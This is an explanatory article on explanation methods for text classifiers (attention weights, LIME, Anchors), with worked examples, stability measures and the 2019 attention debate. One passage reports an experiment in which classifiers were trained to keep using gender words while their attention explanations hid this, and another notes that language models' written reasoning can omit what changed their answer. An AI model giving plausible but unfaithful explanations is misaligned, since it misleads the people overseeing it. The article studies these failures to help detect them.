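# Explaining text classifiers with attention, LIME and Anchors: cost, instability and fragility

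## Text classifiers and what an explanation of one prediction should do

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag abusive posts, route customer complaints or mark film reviews as positive or negative. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and return a label without a reason for it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed methods that supply a reason afterwards. Three common ones are reading the attention weights inside the network, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Anchors.

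A classifier takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network might receive "unwatchable" as "un", "watch" and "able". It turns each token into a list of numbers, mixes these lists over several layers, and produces one score for each category, or class. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier usually picks the class with the highest probability. In a film-review example from *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" gets a probability of only 0.18 for "negative", its correct class, so the classifier labels it positive. Anyone who wants to fix the mistake needs to know which words caused it, and the probability doesn't show that.

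An explanation has to account for how a working system shortens its input and turns probabilities into labels. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a network to predict which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case involves. The network accepts at most 512 tokens and roughly 80% of the documents are longer, so the researchers kept only the first 256 and last 256 tokens. A word from the dropped middle therefore cannot have influenced the label. The network produces a separate probability for each article. The researchers also chose a separate cut-off for each article, between 0.05 and 0.95, because a fixed cut-off of 0.5 missed nearly all cases under the rarer articles. As a result, a probability of 0.4 can mean "yes" for one article and "no" for another.

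Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define explaining a prediction as presenting words or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of the input relate to the output. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the model. Attention, LIME and Anchors all explain one prediction on one text at a time. They usually produce what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls a highlight explanation, which marks the parts of the input that mattered for the prediction. Attention is a little harder to classify than the other two. Madsen and colleagues group it with models that are interpretable by design, since the weights are part of the network's architecture, but reading the weights from a trained model doesn't change the model, which also fits the definition of post-hoc.

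### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model works.

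Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately built such a case in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, after removing nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a strong clue. Their simplest classifier reached 96.3% accuracy with the gender words in the text and 93.8% without them. It placed 51.4% of its attention weight on those words, so a person who inspected the weights would have noticed the problem. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for attention on gender words. The share fell to 1.3%, but accuracy stayed at 96.2%, well above the 93.8% reached without gender words, so the classifier was still using them even though the explanation no longer showed it. People who were shown manipulated explanations like this believed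 that gender played no part in the predictions.

Because the deception was deliberate and the models are old, the experiment does not show how often attention misleads when nobody is trying to hide anything. It does show that a person cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion by arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct labels, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Sun therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate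 from the other two.

An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs and cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring how faithful it is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Newer language models can write out reasons for their answers, but these don't necessarily replace the older methods because they too can differ from what determined the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that changed the answer, and that models sometimes fail to use details in the text they have just produced.

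### What each method returns and what access it needs

Attention gives each token a weight, which reflects how much of that token's information the network mixed into another part of its computation. LIME gives each word a signed coefficient, positive if the word pushes the prediction towards a class and negative if away from it. Anchors gives a short set of words whose presence keeps the label the same with high probability when the other words change.

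Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of an anchor made up of the words "not" and "bad", which together practically guarantee that the paper's sentiment classifier will answer "positive". An anchor doesn't apply to texts that lack its words. One four-word anchor in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) keeps the label with probability 0.97 where it applies, but it applies to only 12% of texts.

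Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals. LIME normally uses the class probabilities for many altered copies of the text. As originally described, it can also use yes-or-no outputs, but it then misses any change in probability too small to flip the label. Anchors needs only labels, because it checks whether each altered copy gets the same label as the original.

These requirements matter most to people who use a classifier through a commercial interface, sending text to a company's servers and getting only an answer back. They cannot see the model's attention weights unless the company exposes them. LIME works properly if the answer includes probabilities, and Anchors works with or without them. This situation is common enough that Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, call an earlier test of text explanations unrealistic because it assumes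 access to the model's parameters.

LIME and Anchors must be able to query the classifier many times as well as see its answers. By default, LIME sends the classifier 5,000 altered texts to explain a single prediction. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors, makes only one assumption about the model, that it can be queried as often as necessary. Querying that often is expensive when a company charges for each request and difficult when it limits the number of requests.

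### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to check by hand helps show what the methods do. This one accepts only the words "not" and "good" and labels a text positive when the probability of "positive" is above 0.5.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | negative |
| good | 0.9 | positive |
| not | 0.4 | negative |
| (empty text) | 0.5 | negative, by the rule for ties |

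Suppose a classifier labels "not good" as negative and someone wants to know why. Deleting "not" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.2 to 0.9, so "not" clearly matters. The effect of "good" depends on the text around it. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the probability by 0.4, while adding it to "not" lowers the probability by 0.2. This is sensible, since "not good" is more negative than "not" alone. But no single number for "good" can express both effects, so a method that assigns one number per word has to report one of them or average them.

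How a method explains a prediction depends on choices that the user rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs and conclude that all of them make assumptions. For text, one such choice is how to represent the absence of a word. LIME deletes words, whereas Anchors, as originally described, replaces them with other words.

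An interface that returns only labels can hide a word's effect. The toy classifier labels both "not" and "not good" negative, so adding "good" to "not" appears to have no effect.

### Questions to ask of any method, and two measures of agreement

Data scientists who use these tools regularly run into conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them, and 21 said that different methods often disagreed about the same prediction. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing how to settle the matter. Better grounds for choosing come from asking the same things of every method:

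- Is the explanation faithful to the classifier?
- What does it cost, counted in model calls, where one call is one run of the classifier on one text?
- Does it repeat? LIME and Anchors alter texts at random, so a second run on the same text and model can give a different answer, which is run-to-run instability.
- Does it survive rewording? If a slight edit keeps the meaning and the label but changes the explanation, the explanation has rewording fragility.
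- Does it work on a paragraph, where there are many more words to rank than in a sentence?

Tests by repetition and by rewording both require a measure of how far two explanations agree. The interviews by Krishna and colleagues suggest comparing the top features and their order. Their 25 participants typically looked at the top five to ten features. Of these participants, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and 18 paid close attention to the order. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw importance values of different methods, because the values mean different things.

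Top-k overlap is the fraction of the top k words that two explanations share, regardless of their order within the top k. Words are ranked by the absolute value of their weights.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) deals with the order as well. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, devised it for comparing search engine results, where two lists may share only some of their items and the top matters most. Explanations have the same features. The calculation, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out step by step, starts by finding the overlap at every depth: the top word alone, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Call the overlap at depth d the agreement A(d). RBO is a weighted average of these agreements, and the weights shrink by a factor p, between 0 and 1, with each step down:

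RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The sum has infinitely many terms, but an explanation lists only a limited number of words. For a list of five words, the usual solution is to assume that the agreement at depth five stays the same at every greater depth, which adds a final term of p⁵·A(5). The table shows the calculation for two invented explanations of one film review, with p = 0.9.

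| Depth | First run | Second run | Words shared so far | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | slow | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | slow | dull | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | script | script | 3 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | acting | long | 3 | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 5 | long | music | 4 | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| below 5 | | | | 0.80 (assumed) | 0.590 | 0.472 |

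The top-5 overlap is 4/5, or 0.80, and the RBO is 0.75. If the second run had kept "dull" ahead of "slow", the overlap would still be 0.80 but the RBO would rise to 0.85. With p = 0.5, the swap at the top lowers the RBO far more, from 0.97 to 0.47. The parameter p can be thought of as the chance that a reader who has looked at one rank goes on to the next. Corsi and Urbano note that values of 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to readers who look at five and ten items on average, which matches the habits that Krishna and colleagues recorded.

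Published RBO scores should be read with some care. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) prints a version of the formula that stops at the end of the list and omits the final term. At p = 0.9, two identical five-word lists would score 0.41 under that version and 1 under the full one. RBO does not apply to anchors, because an anchor is an unordered set of words, so anchors can only be compared by counting the words they share.

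Whether an explanation looks stable can also depend on the measure used. Burger and colleagues took a patient's description of heartburn, changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and compared LIME's explanations before and after. The similarity of the two lists is 0.75 under RBO with p = 0.5, 0.6 by top-5 overlap, and 0.10 under their version of Kendall's tau, which penalises every rank where the words differ. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since "vomit" cannot appear in the explanation of a text that no longer contains it. Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms such as "vomit" and "puked".

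## Attention weights: how to read them and why they can mislead

Many text classifiers are transformers, networks in which attention weights set how much information each token takes in from the others at every layer. The network computes these weights whenever it classifies a text, so reading them requires no extra model calls. But turning them into an explanation requires several choices, and the weights leave out part of what determines the label.

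### From a text to a row of weights

Most transformer classifiers put an extra token, called the classification token, in front of the text. It doesn't represent a word but gathers information from the other tokens, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each class. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) write out this calculation for a small sentiment classifier with one attention layer.

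The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys only serve to set the weights. The more closely the classification token's query q matches the key kₜ of token t, the more weight token t receives. The value vₜ is the information that the token supplies. To measure the match, the network multiplies q and kₜ number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the length of the two lists. It then applies the softmax function, which makes every score positive and scales the results so that they sum to one:

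αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d)

The classification token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight αₜ. The final layer converts that sum into a single number, and the classifier labels the text positive if the number is above zero.

Every token has a query, so the full set of weights is a square table with one row per token. To explain a classification, researchers normally read the classification token's row, because the label depends on what that token receives.

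This example uses the invented text "dull but pretty" and omits the classification token's attention weight on itself. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so one can apply it to each word's value separately.

| Token | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value after the final layer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| but | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
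| pretty | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |

The contributions add up to −0.5, so the label is negative. Highlighting words by attention weight would mark "but" most strongly, although it adds nothing to the sum. The weights also don't show that the contributions of "dull" and "pretty" have opposite signs, since softmax never produces a negative number. A weight of 0.6 would look the same whether the value it multiplies was 0, −2 or +1.

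A token that adds nothing to the sum can still affect the output. Without "but", the weights of "dull" and "pretty" would grow to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would fall to −1.25. By taking up attention, "but" was weakening the effect of "dull". This matters less in a text of several hundred tokens, where a single weight is usually so small that removing it barely changes the others.

### Combining heads and layers

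A real model produces many such rows. Each layer contains several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with their own matrices. The standard version of BERT, a widely used transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one text yields 144 tables of weights. Someone who wants one number per word has to combine them.

The usual ways to combine the heads in a layer are to take the average or the maximum of their weights, and these can rank words differently. Suppose a second head gives "dull" 0.5, "but" 0.1 and "pretty" 0.4. The averages are then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so "dull" ranks first, while the maxima are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so "but" ranks first. Lopardo and colleagues show a sentiment classifier's prediction for which both methods rank "popular" as the most important word. None of the five other explanations they computed for that prediction ranks "popular" first, though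 all seven mark "questionable" as highly significant.

Layers are harder to combine than heads. After the first layer, the list of numbers at the position of "good" no longer describes "good" alone, because it has taken in information from the words around it. A large weight on that position in the last layer is therefore a weight on a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout that traces the mixture back to the original words. It has three steps:

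1. Average the heads in each layer to get one table W per layer.
2. Replace W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the table that gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Transformer layers add their input to their output, so part of each token's earlier information passes through unchanged, and the second half of the formula stands for that part.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers together and read the classification token's row of the product.

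The next table applies these steps to an invented two-layer model whose input is "not good". Each cell lists the weights on the classification token, on "not" and on "good", in that order.

| Row | Averaged weights | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
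| Layer 1, "good" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

In the last layer alone, "good" has eight times the weight of "not". Rollout gives "not" a weight of 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.37. The same calculation gives "good" 0.28 and leaves 0.35 for the classification token. The ranking of the two words reverses because the position of "good" had already incorporated much information from "not" in the first layer.

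Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the top of the network. They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

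That improvement did not carry over to a text classifier. In the last layer of a DistilBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained to classify film-review sentences, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, are a different measure from the one used in the earlier comparison, and the sample was only 100 sentences. Still, correlations this low are poor support for any of the three as an explanation.

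Rollout shares the weakness shown in the three-word example, because it uses only the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists what rollout leaves out: the value vectors, the output matrices that follow them, the normalisation steps, and the small networks that process each token between attention layers. In GPT-style models, a token can also draw only on earlier tokens. According to Abnar and Zuidema, this makes both rollout and flow favour the beginning of the text unless the user corrects for it.

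### The 2019 debate

The best-known experiments on whether attention explains predictions date from 2019. They used a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction. To check agreement, they trained classifiers on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how the output changes when one word is deleted. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For full-length film reviews, the average tau was 0.37 with gradients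 and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. For posts about hockey or baseball, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

The recurrent network seems to cause much of the mismatch. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. A recurrent network can spread information from any word to every position, so the weight on a position may reflect words other than the one there.

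They then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. Such weights were often easy to find. In one negative film review, the classifier had placed most of its attention on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the output unchanged at 0.01, and random shuffling typically changed it by only 0.006. The main exception was discharge summaries that the classifier had labelled as showing diabetes. In these, a few words indicated the diagnosis, and taking attention off them changed the prediction.

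Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that a long tail of unimportant words can lower Kendall's tau. But those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either, so noise is unlikely to fully explain attention's weaker agreement.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the most important inputs to the attention layer, not the most important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer. On four datasets of reviews and questions, they compared erasing the highest weight with erasing a randomly chosen one. Erasing the highest weight had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases, but in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the label.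 This was surprising because these models spread their attention over sentences, typically ten or fewer per text.

One reason may be that texts are repetitive, so several sentences each suffice for the same label. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights one after another, in ranked order, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients often needed fewer still. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simple network. The test covers only one attention layer at the end of a network, and Serrano and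 Smith warn that the multi-head attention used in transformers could behave differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but criticised the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce those weights. They also had not checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all, which Wiegreffe and Pinter tested by retraining the classifiers with equal weights on every position. The table shows their results beside the earlier correlations. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

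| Dataset | Attention–gradient correlation, recurrent network | F1 with learned attention | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Posts: hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Discharge summaries: anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
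| Discharge summaries: diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Attention makes almost no difference on the first two datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter set them aside, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The hockey and baseball posts, which gave the worst correlations, should therefore count for little. But the correlations are still below 0.5 on the medical datasets, where attention clearly helps.

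Instead of searching by hand, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This worked, but the effect was smaller. On full film reviews, the imitating model reached an F1 of 0.906, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. So two working models can agree on nearly all their predictions and still give quite different attention explanations.

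Their strongest evidence in favour of attention comes from using the weights in a second, simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. With weights from an imitator, it scored only 0.503. The pattern was similar for film reviews, but not for anaemia, where the imitator's weights worked as well as the originals. Ordinary training therefore seems to put attention on informative words. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words for its prediction, because weights can be useful to a second network without describing how the first one works.

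*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates one way in which attention weights can fail to show which words mattered to a prediction. The paper describes a film-review classifier that could place attention only on the first five words of a review and on four meaningless tokens, the letters A to D, which were added to every review. The query was computed from the whole text. For positive reviews, 68% of the weight went to the letter A. For negative ones, 93.5% went to the letters, almost all of it to B, C and D. The network had already determined the label when it computed the weights, and the choice of letter encoded that label for the next step, so a heatmap of the weights would be worthless as an explanation. Because the design encourages such a code by hiding most of the review from the attention layer, the result doesn't show how common the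 problem is in ordinary classifiers. It does weaken the argument based on the second network, since weights that encode the label could also help a simpler model to classify.

None of this shows that attention is always wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction cautious. Their conclusion has held up for recurrent networks.

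### Attention in retrained models

A trained model normally gives the same attention weights for the same text every time, whereas LIME and Anchors explanations vary from run to run. Retraining the model can change the weights, because training starts from random numbers and the examples are presented in random order.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each of their classifiers with eight different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The attention weights hardly changed for film-review sentences, but for discharge summaries without diabetes they changed so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable. This is possibly because a text without evidence for a disease has no particular words for attention to focus on. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared the 20% of words with the most attention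 across ten training runs and found unstable attention in recurrent classifiers and in convolutional ones, which process a few neighbouring words at a time.

Transformers have this problem too. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) repeated the training of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 journalistic texts, changing only the random seed. This produced sizeable groups of models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy, whose explanations of the same text could be compared. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, note that such retraining can produce significantly different explanations. They report that the size of the effect depends on the context, the class and the task. The effect differs between classes marked by a few telltale words and classes marked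 by the absence of such words.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that in GPT-like text-generating models, attention heads in the middle layers change most between training runs, and that deeper models are less stable. The running total to which every layer adds its output was much more stable than the heads. Training with weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, made the heads considerably more stable.

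An attention map describes one trained copy of a classifier. A company that documents its system with attention maps needs to produce them again after an update, even if the accuracy is unchanged. Different maps from two equally accurate copies don't prove that either map is unfaithful, since the copies may work differently.

### What gradients and LIME include that attention leaves out

The experiments of 2019 measured how far attention and other explanations diverge. Lopardo and colleagues derived the reason mathematically for their one-layer classifier. For a single head, write V and K for the matrices that produce the values and keys, w for the final layer, and v̄ for the attention-weighted average of all the values. The gradient of the output with respect to token t is then

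gradient(t) = αₜ × [Vᵀw + (w·(vₜ − v̄) / √d) × Kᵀq]

With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads. The weight αₜ multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. But the brackets also contain the value matrix and the final layer, and neither appears in an attention map. The term Vᵀw describes how a change in the token alters the information it supplies. The rest describes how the change alters the attention weights, and it depends on whether the token's value is above or below the average. In "dull but pretty", the average value after the final layer is −0.5 and the value for "but" is 0, so more attention to "but" would raise the output. This is the same dilution effect found earlier by deleting the word.

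LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a version that swaps words for an unknown-word placeholder. With many altered copies and a long text, they prove that the coefficient of a word that occurs once is approximately

coefficient(t) ≈ 3/2 × [αₜ (w·vₜ) − αₕ (w·vₕ)]

Here αₕ and vₕ are the placeholder's weight and value at the same position in a text made up entirely of placeholders. LIME therefore measures attention times value, relative to the placeholder's contribution. If that contribution is zero, the formula gives "but" 0, "dull" −0.9 and "pretty" +0.15. Three words are far too few for the approximation to be accurate, but the coefficients show the signs for "dull" and "pretty" and that "but" adds nothing, neither of which the attention weights showed. The formula also shows that LIME's explanation has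 a weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of placeholder, because a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a coefficient near zero.

These results hold for a classifier with one attention layer and without the additional nonlinear steps of a full transformer. The LIME theorem also assumes that no word occurs twice, although its predictions matched LIME's output well in tests on reviews with repeated words. Lopardo and colleagues do not claim that the formulas carry over to deeper networks, where the approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. But an attention map contains no information about the values, however many layers the network has.

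### Attention as one ingredient of an explanation

Since 2025, several methods have combined attention weights with information the weights lack. One approach multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on that weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested this on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. They set negative gradients to zero, averaged the products over all layers and heads, and used the classification token's row to rank the tokens. To test the ranking, they hid the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the prediction dropped. Allowing for uncertainty, the method did about as well as SHAP, which estimates each word's effect by running the model on many partly hidden copies of the text. Using attention weights alone did notably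 worse.

Eggen and colleagues present their method as a way of calculating Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. As they point out, for the version that uses the classification token, the formula only multiplies the original products by a constant. The good result is therefore due to the gradients. But setting the negative gradients to zero makes the explanation omit words that count against the label.

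Another approach is to learn from data which heads to trust. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a small model that takes each head's weights as separate inputs and predicts how a language model's output would change if part of its source text were missing. Once trained, it attributes about as well as methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. With 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, the model produces 1,152 attention values for each image region, and the predictor learns how to weight them instead of averaging them. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps a fixed rule, but extends Abnar and Zuidema's flow calculation so that the capacities can come from other quantities derived from attention.

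A learned explanation method depends on its training targets. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which words people or a language model had highlighted as reasons for the label. Its input was 24 attention weights per token, from the classification token to that token and back, for each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. The network matched human highlights better than 13 other methods, including on tasks it had not trained on, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible. It would struggle with a classifier that relies on a spurious clue, because no human annotator would have highlighted the clue. The effect of removing text, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* predicts, is a better training target for faithfulness.

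People often ask for an explanation because a prediction looks wrong, but the learned methods may work less well on wrong predictions. Both Mihaila and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* trained only on cases the underlying model got right, on the grounds that attention patterns are more reliable there. Mihaila also scored the method only on correct predictions.

### Where raw attention is still useful

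Raw attention weights directly show how a network mixes information, so they are sound evidence for claims about that mixing. Earlier studies reviewed by Eggen and colleagues found some heads in BERT that follow particular grammatical relations and others that attend to tokens a fixed number of positions away. These findings describe how the network works and do not imply that a grammatical relation caused a label.

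The weights are also more trustworthy when the model mixes little information between words before the attention layer. In the simple models of 2019, where each position still represented one word, attention agreed reasonably well with gradients and with the effects of erasing words. Someone who builds such a model can first train a copy with equal attention weights to check whether attention improves its accuracy. They would still need the values to tell whether each word counts for or against a class.

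In an ordinary transformer classifier, attention can serve as a quick first look. Heavy weight on a name, a gender word or a formatting mark is a good reason to delete that token and see whether the prediction changes. Tokens with little weight should be tested too, because a classifier can rely on words that get almost no attention, as the manipulated biography classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues did. Anyone who publishes an attention map should say which layers it covers and how the heads were combined, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether a different choice would have ranked another word highest.

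## LIME: fitting a linear model to texts with words deleted

LIME deletes words from a text, records how the probability of a class changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation.

LIME deletes random sets of words. Deleting one word at a time would be simpler, but it fails when several words would each be enough for the label. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains "idiot" or "moron", and a message contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem with decision trees, where changing one word at a time often had no effect on the prediction. With random sets, some of the altered copies lack both insults, so the surrogate gives each insult a positive coefficient.

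### The algorithm

The text version of LIME works as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the text and call their number d. "Dull plot, dull acting, nice music" has five if one ignores capitals, because "dull" counts once.
2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If s is 2 and the words are "dull" and "music", the perturbed text is "plot, acting, nice".
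3. Repeat step 2 until there are n texts, counting the original as the first. The default is n = 5,000.
4. Run the classifier on all n texts and record the probability of the class in question.
5. Give each text a weight that shrinks as more words are missing.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present.
7. Report the words with the largest coefficients, ignoring signs. The default is ten words.

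The weights in step 5 depend on a distance between texts. LIME describes each perturbed text by a list of d ones and zeros, with a one for every word it keeps. The original text is a list of ones. The cosine distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a text with s of its d distinct words missing, this comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The weight πᵢ of text i is then

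πᵢ = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν (the Greek letter nu) determines how quickly the weight falls. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the default as 0.25. The official LIME package multiplies the distance by 100, so its equivalent default is 25. For "plot, acting, nice", s/d is 0.4, the distance is 0.225 and the weight is 0.67. The weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing, so deleting "the" and "a" lowers it as much as deleting "not" and "good".

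Step 6 uses ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Write yᵢ for the classifier's probability on text i, and zᵢⱼ for the one or zero that marks whether text i keeps word j. LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The penalty strength λ is 1 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty has little effect with 5,000 texts and a few dozen distinct words, because the first sum is then far larger than the second.

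Since s is equally likely to be any value up to d, the average perturbed text lacks slightly more than half of the original's distinct words. For a text with 50 distinct words, only about 100 of the 5,000 copies lack just one. LIME therefore fits its linear model mostly to heavily cut texts, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The weights partly correct for this, since in a long text the copies missing more than half the words make up about half of the sample but less than a fifth of the total weight.

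### Reading the coefficients

Each coefficient estimates how much the presence of a word adds to the probability. In an example from the official package's guide, 500 decision trees vote on whether a newsgroup post comes from an atheist or a Christian group. For one post, the classifier gives "atheism" a probability of 0.57. LIME attributes 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", two words from the message's technical header. If the surrogate is accurate, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the guide, the classifier's actual output is close to this.

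The classifier's 92.4% accuracy on test posts did not reveal that it relied on headers. "Posting", another header word, appears in 21.6% of the training posts, but only two of those posts are from the Christian group. A classifier that has learned this pattern will do badly on texts without such headers.

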